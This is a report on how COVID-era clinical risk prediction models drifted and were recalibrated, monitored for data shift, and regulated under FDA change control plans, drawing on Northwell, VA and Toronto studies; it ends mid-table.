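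The slope is needed when predictions are too extreme or too cautious. *Perioperative risk scores* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts risks near 100% for patients whose true risk is 75%, and near 0% for patients whose true risk is 25%. A slope below 1 can correct both errors, which no single upward or downward shift can do.

A Colombian study, *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality* (2026), used both numbers to adapt the 4C Mortality Score, a British tool for predicting COVID-19 deaths. The correction, a = −1.049 and b = 0.781, lowers a predicted risk of death from 80% to 51%, from 40% to 20%, and from 10% to 6%. After the correction, the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.00. This suggests the arithmetic is right but is little evidence of how accurate the tool will be for future patients, because this kind of regression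 always matches the average in the data it was fitted to.

### Five ways to update the model

Levy and colleagues compared recalibration with more ambitious updates. Intercept-only recalibration fixes b at 1 and estimates only a. Re-estimation keeps the same inputs but fits all their weights again, and the most extensive update also chooses the inputs afresh from the full list of candidates, which covered demographic details, vital signs, existing illnesses and blood tests. The team tried these on the NOCOS model, on an ordinary logistic regression and on boosted decision trees, a more flexible method that can capture complicated patterns. The results for the 25,677 later patients were:

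| Update | NOCOS: ICI | NOCOS: AUROC | Boosted trees: ICI | Boosted trees: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.758 | 0.109 | 0.762 |
| Intercept only | 0.021 | 0.753 | 0.015 | 0.759 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.755 | 0.016 | 0.759 |
| New weights, same inputs | 0.014 | 0.749 | 0.015 | 0.749 |
| New weights and new inputs | 0.019 | 0.758 | 0.017 | 0.736 |

The original NOCOS model had a calibration error of 0.047 at Long Island Jewish Hospital in the spring of 2020. This was already above the threshold for an update, even though the patients came from the same weeks as those used to build the model. Among the later patients the error was 0.119, so predictions were off by almost 12 percentage points on average. Its ability to rank patients hardly changed, with an AUROC of 0.772 at Long Island Jewish and 0.758 among the later patients, so a team that monitored only AUROC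 would have seen little reason to update the model.

Every update method removed most of the error. Levy and colleagues chose to adjust the intercept and slope for NOCOS because this requires few patients and keeps the same inputs. The adjusted calculator performed similarly for men and women, for different racial and ethnic groups, and across the variants.

Recalibration with a positive slope cannot change the order of patients scored by the same version of a model. AUROC drops slightly, from 0.758 to 0.755, because the study pools patients from the whole two years and so compares people scored by different versions. The larger drop for boosted trees, from 0.762 to 0.736, is a real loss of discrimination caused by rebuilding a flexible model on only 2,000 patients.

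The Bayesian variant is a compromise between recalibration and refitting. It treats the old weights as a starting belief and lets new data move each of them. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, write the belief about the weights β before update u as

β(u) ~ N(β̂(u − 1), Σ̂(u − 1)/ξ).

Here β̂(u − 1) is the previous estimate, Σ̂(u − 1) describes its uncertainty, and ξ is a "forgetting factor" of at most 1. With ξ = 0.9, the variance grows by about 11% before each update, which gives recent patients more influence. Levy and colleagues applied a similar method to the logistic regression at every position of the window, regardless of the ICI. Calibration error fell from 0.116 to 0.024, a slightly smaller drop than with the other updates. Bayesian updating can also be slow. In Tanner and colleagues' study,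 a single update on a million records took 12 to 24 hours.

The true error in use might be somewhat higher than these figures suggest. They pool two years of predictions, so overestimates in one month can cancel underestimates in another. The team also chose the window length and the 0.03 threshold by rerunning the simulation up to November 15, 2021, so most of the test period influenced the settings. Neither problem could plausibly account for a fall in error from 0.119 to 0.016.

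### Why the simplest update was nearly enough

The original model's average error, 11.9 percentage points, is almost the same as the rise in survival, 12.1 points. This suggests that the model's main fault was that it was still calibrated to the death rate of March and April 2020. Older patients and those with failing kidneys remained at higher risk than others, so the model's weights were still useful. The results of the Bayesian method support this explanation, because that method could change every weight separately, yet Levy and colleagues found that recalibration reasonably approximated the weights it produced.

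Refitting also requires learning more from the same patients. At the later death rate, a window of 2,000 patients contains only about 220 deaths. That is plenty for estimating an intercept, but less reliable for estimating half a dozen weights, and much less reliable for choosing among dozens of possible inputs.

A single shift would have worked less well if conditions had changed for only some patients. Dexamethasone, for example, did not help patients without respiratory failure, so moving everyone's log-odds by the same amount would make predictions too optimistic for those patients and too pessimistic for ventilated ones. Refitting can correct this only if the records contain information that distinguishes the groups. Vaccination status was not among the candidate inputs at Northwell, so none of the updates could directly distinguish vaccinated from unvaccinated patients.

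Tanner and colleagues simulated the arrival of a new treatment, offered to the oldest patients first. In a version with 1,000 new patients a month, models that were never updated overestimated risk, and 44% to 69% fewer patients died than predicted. Recalibrating the intercept every quarter reduced that gap to roughly 22% to 28%. Refitting the model, which could include the treatment as an input, brought predicted and actual deaths to within about 2% of each other. But when the treatment also went to a small group with another illness, there was often too little data to refit the model, and recalibration gave better predictions than refitting. Bayesian updating did well in both cases.

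When nothing changed in the simulation, the updated models were slightly less well calibrated than the original, because each update added some noise. This is a reason to use a trigger like Northwell's, which leaves the calculator unchanged while its error is small.

In a harder test, Tanner and colleagues used British health records from a million adults to predict each person's risk of both catching COVID-19 and dying of it within 70 days. This risk rises and falls with each wave. They recalibrated the model's intercept on data from August to October 2020, when few people died, and tested the model on data from November to January, when a large wave arrived. Roughly 24 times as many people died as the recalibrated model predicted, compared with 1.8 times as many as the original model predicted. The refitted and Bayesian-updated models were almost exactly right on average, probably because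 they could use local infection rates as a new input. In the next quarter, as the wave receded, the original model had the smallest error.

The Northwell calculator had an easier task because it predicts death among people already in hospital, so the number of infections outside matters much less, and because survival rose in each successive period. An update based on past patients lags behind a steady trend but still moves predictions in the right direction. If the trend reverses, the same update can make predictions worse.

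Larger updates carry another risk because they can change which patients come first. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) added laboratory results to models for 78,475 emergency department visits. Predictions improved overall, but patients without laboratory results moved down the list. Of the patients without results who needed admission, only 4.2% appeared in the top fifth of the updated list, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining on the old inputs. Recalibration avoids this by keeping patients in the same order, which Tanner and colleagues suggest also makes an update less confusing for users.

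A hospital can change methods over time. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes work by Davis and colleagues on a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, a monitoring system led them to retrain the model once and recalibrate it twice, while the original model overestimated the risk.

### Models from other waves and other countries

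The New York model needed so much correction partly because its first patients were unusual. Van Klaveren and colleagues, who tested the first-wave New York model on second-wave patients, also tested a Dutch model called COPE and tried each model in the other country. They measured calibration with the E-statistic, which is defined the same way as the ICI.

| Model | Second-wave patients | AUC | Average calibration error |
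|---|---|---|---|
| COPE (Dutch) | Netherlands | 0.82 | 0.8 points |
| COPE (Dutch) | New York | 0.78 | 2.9 points |
| NOCOS (New York) | New York | 0.77 | 5.1 points |
| NOCOS (New York) | Netherlands | 0.81 | 4.0 points |

The Dutch model was better calibrated in New York than the NOCOS model, which was built there. Dutch mortality had barely changed between waves, from 10.8% to 10.0%, and New York's had fallen to 10.1% by the second wave. Dutch first-wave patients were apparently a better basis for predicting New York's second wave than New York's own first-wave patients, who had died at about twice the rate. The NOCOS model ranked Dutch patients by risk more accurately than it ranked New Yorkers, although it overestimated the Dutch patients' risk.

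Van Klaveren and colleagues traced much of the Dutch error to fitting the model only to patients from March 2020, which made it overestimate second-wave mortality by 7.1 percentage points. Using the whole first wave cut the overestimate to 2.3 points, and adding the date of admission cut it to 0.5. The same steps helped much less in New York, where the overestimates were 7.1, 7.2 and 5.2 points. Adding the date helps if the early trend indicates where mortality will settle, which the early trend in New York did not.

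Predictions of different outcomes for the same patients can also drift by different amounts. While NOCOS overestimated deaths in New York's second wave, its companion model for mechanical ventilation was well calibrated, with an average error of 1.7 points. Recalibrating both models would have been a mistake, so each outcome needs its own check.

The problem extended well beyond two countries. de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, tested eight models on 46,914 patients from 18 countries. Most of the models predicted too many deaths on average. The 4C Mortality Score ranked patients best, with a pooled C statistic (equivalent to the AUROC here) of 0.80, but 29% fewer patients died than it predicted.

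Performance varied widely around these averages from place to place. In a new hospital or country, actual deaths could plausibly range from about a fifth of the number the 4C score predicted to more than twice as many. A Chinese model by Xie and colleagues looked excellent on average, with actual deaths at 96% of the number predicted, but its calibration slope was 0.45. Its predictions were much too high for high-risk patients and much too low for low-risk patients, and the errors cancelled out. De Jong and colleagues concluded that hospitals should adjust both the intercept and the slope to local data before using even the best models.

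### Whether better calibration improves care

Calibration matters to a doctor who acts when a predicted risk crosses a threshold. Levy and colleagues therefore calculated the calculator's net benefit, which credits a model for each patient it correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. A doctor who would act at a 20% risk of death in effect accepts four false alarms to catch one patient who would die, so the penalty for each false alarm is a quarter of the credit for a correct flag.

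Suppose 109 of 1,000 patients will die. A well-calibrated model might flag 65 of them along with 178 survivors, for a score of 65 − 178/4, or about 20. A model that exaggerates risk puts more patients above the threshold for flagging. If it flags 93 of those who will die and 446 survivors, its score is 93 − 446/4, or about −18. That is worse than flagging nobody, which scores 0, even though the model catches more of the patients who die.

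The original Northwell models had negative net benefit across a wide range of decision thresholds, while the updated models generally had positive net benefit. Levy and colleagues add that average errors of nine or ten percentage points could delay decisions and make users lose trust in the tool. But they calculated net benefit from records, assuming that doctors act on the predicted risk, and did not observe whether patients lived longer. A high risk of death is also an imperfect guide to treatment because, as de Jong and colleagues point out, the patients most likely to die are not necessarily those who would gain most from intensive care.

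One way to evaluate a prediction tool without a randomized trial is to compare patients whose scores fall just above the treatment cutoff with those just below it, who are nearly alike except for the treatment. But when a model updates itself, earlier patients' outcomes affect later patients' scores, which violates an assumption of the usual analysis. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating each patient's score under every earlier version of the model and comparing patients whose whole sets of scores are similar. In a simulated heart-disease prevention program, this method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7.

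### Automatic updating in 2025 and 2026

Northwell's staff used the calculator extensively during the pandemic for triage, conversations about palliative care, and planning beds and staffing. But Levy and colleagues only simulated the automatic updating, using stored records. They say that it "could be operationalized" cheaply on one workstation, with a dashboard to alert clinicians and engineers to each change. The press release gives a stronger impression, calling the framework "crucial to provide clinicians accurate predictions" throughout the pandemic.

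No published account from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a bedside risk score that recalibrates itself in live use. Even manual updates are uncommon. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models that hospitals and clinics had put into use, drawing on papers published up to the start of 2024. Developers had updated only seven of them, four by recalibration. The time until the update was reported for only one of the seven, and it was two years. The review found no pragmatic randomized trials of the models' effects on care.

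Many hospitals lack the monitoring that would trigger an update. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), staff at most institutions described improvised checks. One informatics chief at a large academic medical center said that about five years earlier they "weren't monitoring anything", and then started with yearly checks. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

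When models are updated regularly, people usually stay in charge of the updates. Britain used the QCOVID model to decide whom to vaccinate first and whom to advise to shield at home. *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality* (2020) reports that its predictions of death for high-risk people were already inaccurate in May and June 2020, and that recalibration improved them. Its developers later released a version refitted to the second wave and another that accounted for vaccination. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) describes a radiology system that retrains on radiologists' corrections almost immediately, but the guide discourages retraining without supervision. Tanner and colleagues also warn against too much automation, because clinicians may notice a change before it shows in the data.

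The most similar recent design to Northwell's comes from a microbiology laboratory. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* (2026) describes a tool that screens *Klebsiella* bacteria for resistance to carbapenems, a group of last-resort antibiotics. Its monitoring software raises an alert if any of four measures falls below a fixed target, such as 90% specificity. The protocol calls for retraining every six months and after every alert, and a new version replaces the old one only if it ranks recent samples at least as well. The correct answers come from routine resistance tests, which typically take days, so the software can detect a failure much sooner than a calculator that has to wait 28 days for each patient's outcome.

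## Detecting drift before outcomes are known: hospitals in Toronto and the US Veterans system

Northwell could check a survival prediction after four weeks, but the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) has to wait three months to check the risk score it uses nationwide. An inaccurate score can mislead staff throughout that time, so researchers have tried to detect drift without waiting for outcomes.

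### The Veterans risk score

The Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score estimates the probability that a veteran in primary care will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. The VA calculates it every week for more than five million people, using their diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and recent use of care. It converts the probabilities into percentiles from 0 to 99, and several VA programs treat everyone at 90 or above as high-risk.

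Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, tested a version fitted to 2016 data on 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. They took each veteran's score from December and checked outcomes the following March. Their annual figures give this picture for the 90th-percentile cutoff:

| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Actual rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Share of flags that were correct |
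|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 48% | 8.5% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 48% | 8.5% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 47% | 8.5% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 50% | 8.7% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 48% | 8.8% | 14.3% |

The true-positive rate is another name for sensitivity, and the false-positive rate is 100% minus specificity. Over the whole period, the share of flags that were correct (positive predictive value) fell by four percentage points, and the higher false-positive rate led to about 18,000 more false alarms.

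Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Between the 2019 and 2020 scores, which they treat as the pandemic period, the share of flags that were correct fell from 15.7% to 14.3%. The true-positive rate also fell, from 50.2% to 48.0%, equivalent to about 3,500 fewer veterans correctly identified, but this second drop could be due to chance.

The largest drop came between the 2018 and 2019 scores, which falls between the study's two short comparison periods, although the study describes the most pronounced changes as occurring during the pandemic. Outcomes for the December 2019 scores were complete by March 2020, so the pandemic could have affected only the last two or three weeks. Nearly all admissions and deaths would have had to stop in those weeks to lower the outcome rate by 20%, so something else must have contributed. Kolla and colleagues mention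 better data and new diagnostic criteria among the things that can change a recorded rate.

### Why more of the flags were wrong

Kolla and colleagues identify two mechanisms: the outcome became rarer, and the inputs changed. Nineteen inputs, including office visits, telehealth, days in hospital and some laboratory results, shifted noticeably, mostly between 2019 and 2020. Each had little influence on the score, but their combined influence was large.

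The arithmetic suggests that the rarer outcome did most of the damage. Because the cutoff is a percentile, the VA flags about 10% of veterans however healthy they are, so

share of correct flags = true-positive rate × outcome rate / 0.10.

The true-positive rate was 48% at both the start and end of the period, while the outcome rate and the share of flags that were correct each fell by about a fifth. Consistent with this, performance drifted just as much when the team refitted the model without the inputs that had shifted. The AUC also stayed stable, although predictions became poorly calibrated for the veterans at highest risk.

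Recalibration would correct the probabilities but leave every veteran's percentile the same. To cut false alarms, the VA would need a cutoff based on the recalibrated probability, so that it flags fewer people when fewer are at risk. But choosing the top tenth still makes sense if a program has places for a fixed number of patients.

### The effect on a palliative care measure

The VA also uses the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit as one measure of the quality of its care. In the version Kolla and colleagues calculated, this share was 2.9% in 2018, 2.6% in 2019 and 2.8% in 2020. From 2018 to 2020, false positives rose from 81.6% to 85.7% of the high-risk group, and from 61.2% to 69.1% of those who received palliative care.

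The group of people covered by the measure changed, even though the measure itself looks fairly steady. The study's percentages imply that about 6% of correctly flagged veterans received a visit in both 2018 and 2020, compared with about 2% of false positives. Even if care for each of these groups had not changed, the change in the mix would have lowered the measure from 2.9% to 2.7%, and a manager could have mistaken this for worse care. A false positive here means someone who was flagged but stayed alive and out of hospital for 90 days, so some of these veterans may still have needed palliative care.

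### How the Toronto monitor works

All of these findings depended on known outcomes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that does not need them. The study used records of 143,049 patients on general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. The monitor tracks a neural network that estimates, every 24 hours, whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. The network uses 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports.

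The monitor works as follows:

1. The software takes a sample of past patients and a sample from the most recent 14 days, which is slightly longer than the average stay.
2. It runs each patient's record through a model trained on the older data and keeps only the predicted probabilities. This reduces dozens of measurements to a simple summary that reflects what matters to the model.
3. It measures the difference between the old and new predictions with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
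4. If a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (P < 0.01), it raises an alarm.
5. It moves the 14-day window forward by one day and starts again.

MMD uses a similarity function k, which is high for two patients with nearly the same predictions and close to zero for two with very different ones. In simplified form,

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

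If nothing has changed, new patients resemble old ones as much as they resemble each other, and the MMD is close to zero. Because MMD compares whole distributions, it can also detect when predictions become more extreme while their average stays the same. A common way to find the P value is to pool the old and new patients, split them at random many times, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed.

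A daily test at the 1% level would give false alarms on three or four days a year even if nothing changed. These alarms would probably cluster, because neighbouring 14-day windows share 13 days.

The monitor detected changes in patients' ages, in arrivals from nursing homes, and in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. After the changes in testing, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, the monitor found no shift. It also found none when the team pooled the pandemic months, but with the 14-day windows it detected shifts in April 2020, during the first wave. Pooling probably diluted a short, sharp change with data from calmer months.

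### Transfer learning and retraining in Toronto

To handle differences between hospitals, Subasri and colleagues tried a form of transfer learning, retraining only the network's final layer on data from the new hospital. Models trained at academic hospitals had less need for this because they worked at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did worse at academic ones. For patients aged 65 or older, the AUROC fell by 0.05.

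Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both types of hospital. Training only on community data raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals, but with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04, the two results are hard to tell apart. But performance at academic hospitals steadily declined as the team added community patients to the training set.

To study changes over time, the team simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020. Retraining the model when the monitor raised an alarm worked better than retraining it at fixed intervals or leaving it unchanged. The best settings were an update interval of 120 days and training data from the previous 60 days. Training for longer caused the network to lose useful patterns learned from earlier patients, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

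The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper reports that drift-triggered retraining raised the AUROC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. This is hard to believe, because AUROCs for different groups of diagnoses in the study ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. Even if the retrained model scored 0.87, the unchanged model would have scored 0.43, which is worse than chance (0.5). The reported gain may be a misprint.

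Part of the trigger's advantage over fixed schedules may also have come from retraining less often, since the schedules retrained every 7 to 60 days. In the loan study described earlier, a rolling schedule was slightly more accurate but used far more resources. A trigger is probably the better choice where each update is risky or takes a lot of resources, but neither study shows that it always gives better predictions.

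Drift can be detected before outcomes are known, but retraining requires them. An alarm on April 10, 2020 would have led to retraining on patients from about February 10 onward. More than half of that period came before the middle of March, and the newest patients would not yet have had complete two-week outcomes. The updated model would therefore have learned mostly from patients who came before the first wave, even though the monitor could have detected the wave promptly.

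### Whether a shift in the inputs means worse predictions

An input monitor is useful only if the shifts it detects tend to harm predictions. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, found a link between data shifts and model performance in MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. Using 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019, they trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital and tested them on every other year. They then grouped the years by how similar the data were and, separately, by how well the models performed. The two groupings matched significantly in 23 of 24 comparisons.

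But both groupings mainly reflect one event, the hospital's switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. Neighbouring years also tend to resemble each other, so a test that treats the 12 years as independent overstates the strength of the evidence. The study shows that the data and the models' performance changed at about the same time, but not that a monitor would have given early warning. Its data also end before COVID-19.

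At a Munich hospital, a shift in the inputs did coincide with worse predictions. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024) describes 269 models trained on surgical patients from 2014 to 2019. Their average AUROC for predicting death fell from 0.92 in early 2020 to 0.87 during the first wave that April and May. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when deaths are rare, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. A rarer outcome explains the Veterans score's decline but not this one, because the death rate stayed at about 1%. Patients were older and sicker, and many inputs had shifted. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because only 22 first-wave patients died.

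Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust in advance by giving older data less weight, using only data from the last six months before the pandemic, or rescaling the inputs. None of this prevented the decline. Recent data help little against a sudden change if they were all collected before it.

Other models showed little loss of performance. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) followed models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two other German hospitals through 2021. Patients' records grew longer and contained more measurements, but the models' AUROCs did not change significantly. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium without a measurable loss of clinical usefulness. The team, most of whom worked for the software company Dedalus HealthCare, reported no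 surge in alerts during the pandemic.

Even so, the share of patients with a sepsis alert at one hospital rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis did not become more common. The rise was gradual and began before COVID-19. At the other hospital, the share stayed near 13%. A hospital therefore can't assume a model that is stable elsewhere will produce a stable workload for its own staff.

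### Alarms about harmless changes

Two researchers from the Toronto study also co-wrote *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), which argues against treating every shift as a failure. On a hospital dataset, a model trained to predict death within 14 days using patients from before 2018 showed little or no loss of performance in later years. Standard shift detectors raised more false alarms on this dataset than the team's own method, D3M.

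D3M checks whether the old data still determine what the model should predict. It generates many variants of the model that are consistent with the old data, finds the one that disagrees most with the original on new patients, and measures how often the two disagree. It raises an alarm if that rate is higher than in almost all samples of old patients. In a test with a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52, predictions clearly got worse when older patients were added, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives. It is less dependable with little data. In a test on samples of 50 heart patients, it caught harmful shifts 69% of the time on average, but this varied widely between runs.

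False alarms also depend on which data the monitor compares. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for software that reads chest X-rays. They altered the software's internal description of the images in six ways that left every output the same. An MMD test on the internal description raised an alarm all six times, while the same test on the outputs never did. Across 30 changes to the images, such as blur and noise, the test on the internal description raised alarms in 97% of cases and the test on the outputs in 52%. Calibration improved in more than a third of the cases.

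These results support Toronto's decision to compare predictions instead of raw inputs, which probably avoids many useless alarms. But no single monitor was best at predicting every kind of harm. Changes in the outputs better predicted errors in the probabilities, and changes in the internal description better predicted a loss of ranking ability. The changes tested were artificial, so the alarm rates do not apply directly to hospitals.

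### Drift that leaves the inputs unchanged

Missed drift can be more dangerous than a false alarm because nobody knows to investigate. A monitor without outcomes cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, however many patients it covers. D3M has this limitation because its mathematical guarantee assumes that the link from inputs to outcomes has not changed. In Britain's first wave, such a monitor might have detected that patients were changing, but not that similar patients had become much more likely to survive.

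In the Veterans data, the average predicted risk stayed at 3.9% and the median at 1.8% between December 2018 and December 2019, while the actual outcome rate fell from 3.9% to 3.1%. Predictions were then about a quarter too high on average, but a monitor like Toronto's would probably have had little to detect.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm should lead to an investigation before anyone retrains the model, because the same shift can come from new patients or from a fault in the software that supplies the inputs. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* and propose reproducing each kind of change in older data with known outcomes, to estimate how much it harms the model and how much a repair would help. If a laboratory has started reporting a result in different units, the hospital should fix the data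 feed, since retraining would build the fault into the model.

Even a real change in patients may not last. Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, followed surgical patients at the Munich hospital for longer. The AUROC of a model trained before the pandemic fell from 0.951 to 0.914 in the first wave, then recovered without retraining to 0.931 that summer and 0.944 in the second wave. A model retrained with first-wave data scored only 0.907 in the summer. A deep-learning version scored 0.907 without retraining and 0.747 with it.

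Andonov and colleagues warn against retraining too early and suggest running the old and new models side by side for a while. The advice is sensible, but the evidence that retraining does harm is weak. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, and the margins of error overlap. Some of the difference may be due to chance or to rebuilding the model with new settings. Retraining can also disrupt how people work with a tool, as a later section explains.

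Kolla and colleagues recommend alerting users in real time when a tool's performance has changed enough to affect care. An input alarm alone does not show whether predictions have become worse, so it is not enough reason to tell doctors to rely on a tool less. A small sample of recent cases with known outcomes can help show this. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that combines a few such cases with many whose outcomes are unknown. Methods that use no outcomes have to assume that the model is well calibrated, but calibration is often the first thing to change in a crisis.

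How much it helps to detect drift before outcomes are known depends on why the outcomes are missing. If a hospital doubts a tool that reads X-rays, radiologists can check 50 randomly chosen images this week. The Veterans score predicts who will be in hospital within the next 90 days, so extra staff time can't reveal the outcomes any sooner.

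## US rules for changing a medical AI after authorisation

A developer who finds drift and prepares a correction may not be allowed to install it. In the United States, much medical software counts as a medical device, so a company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The company usually has to submit a new application for a significant change to the software.

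The FDA's evidence about a device comes from one version of it, and a new version can fix one fault but introduce another. For example, retraining that reduces false alarms may also cause a tool to miss more patients. The manufacturer has a commercial interest in releasing the update, and few hospitals have the data to check it themselves.

Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. The FDA aims to decide most 510(k) applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. If the odds of death fell as fast as they did in Britain's first wave of COVID-19, they would more than halve in that time, so a recalibration that was exact when the company applied would be badly out of date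 when the FDA approved it.

### Predetermined change control plans

To avoid this delay, the FDA can review planned changes in advance. It proposed the idea in 2019, and in December 2022 Congress added it to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 515C. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

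The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), Brown and Szewczyk describe the same three parts that appeared in the earlier version:

1. In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change and how often it will happen. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
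2. In the modification protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. This includes pass marks chosen in advance.
3. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

If an update misses a pass mark, the manufacturer has to record the failure and hold the update back. The manufacturer can repeat the test only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

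The FDA accepts automatic updates in principle. It considers them more complex than manual ones, suggests limits on how far the software can change by itself, and advises manufacturers to discuss such plans with the agency before applying. A plan can also allow different updates at different hospitals if the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify them. This would suit a tool like the Epic Sepsis Model, whose alert threshold needs to vary between hospitals.

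### Changes outside a plan

A planned change has to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA gives the example of an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer could plan to retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stayed within a set margin. If the retrained model turned out to predict instability in advance, the manufacturer would need a new application to advertise this, because the plan had no method for testing that claim.

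A manufacturer also generally needs a new application to alter the plan or to make a listed change without following the protocol. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. Minor changes that never needed an application don't need a plan either, but the manufacturer still has to document them.

The FDA authorises a plan only as part of an application for the device. A company that starts writing one when a crisis begins therefore has to wait for a review that it could have avoided with a plan already in place.

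### What users learn about a change

The FDA recommends telling users from the start that a device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so they know its performance may change. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. In a webinar on the guidance, three FDA officials mentioned updated instructions and a version history as ways to inform users (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025).

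The agency also asks manufacturers to consider whether users can read the new labelling before they install an update, whether they can refuse the update, and whether they will see the version number beside each result. Another question is whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data and tell users if the new version gives meaningfully different answers. Manufacturers do not have to do all of this, but the rerun could be especially useful to doctors because it could show which patients have moved across the cutoff for intensive care. A notice that average calibration error has fallen from five points to two does not give doctors that information.

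### A plan for recalibrating a mortality score

Suppose a company sells a score that predicts death within 28 days and wants to recalibrate it regularly, much as Levy and colleagues did with the Northwell calculator. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Adjust the intercept and slope separately for each hospital group, at most once a month. Keep the same inputs and weights. |
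| Protocol: data | Fit the correction to 2,000 consecutive patients with complete 28-day follow-up. Test it on different patients. |
| Protocol: pass marks | Average calibration error below three percentage points and lower than the current version's, with no serious worsening for any age group or either sex. |
| Protocol: release | A doctor and an engineer approve the update, and users receive a release note. Restore the old version if the error rises. |
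| Impact assessment | Benefit: predictions match current death rates. Risk: the trend reverses and the score underestimates deaths. |

The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data, but patients from elsewhere are a poor test of a correction designed for one hospital group. The company would therefore have to justify testing on later patients from the same hospitals, and wait for enough of them. At Northwell's admission rates, waiting for another 500 patients would have added about three days to each update in the spring of 2020 and nearly four weeks during the Delta months.

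The limits on each update are also hard to choose in advance. A cautious company might cap the shift in log-odds at 0.5. At Northwell, that cap would have raised average predicted survival from 77% to about 85%, but 89% of later patients survived. A looser cap would allow large mistakes, like the one Tanner and colleagues found after recalibrating a model just before a new wave. One compromise is to let the software make small corrections automatically and require a person to approve larger ones.

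Some changes would be impossible to list in advance. The FDA allows plans to include certain new inputs, but nobody writing a plan in 2019 would have listed COVID-19 vaccination as one.

### Emergency measures in 2020

Congress had not yet created these plans when the pandemic began, so the FDA used other powers. In March 2020 it said it would not object if manufacturers made limited changes to certain remote monitoring devices already on the market without a new 510(k), as long as the changes did not create undue risk. It adopted a similar policy for imaging systems and image-analysis software in April.

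For new products, the FDA could issue an emergency use authorisation. This requires a reasonable belief that a product may be effective, that its benefits outweigh its risks, and that there is no adequate approved alternative. The agency authorised two AI tools that predict deterioration, CLEWICU in a May 2020 letter to CLEW Medical and COViage in a September 2020 letter to Dascena:

| | CLEWICU | COViage |
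|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | May 26, 2020 | September 24, 2020 |
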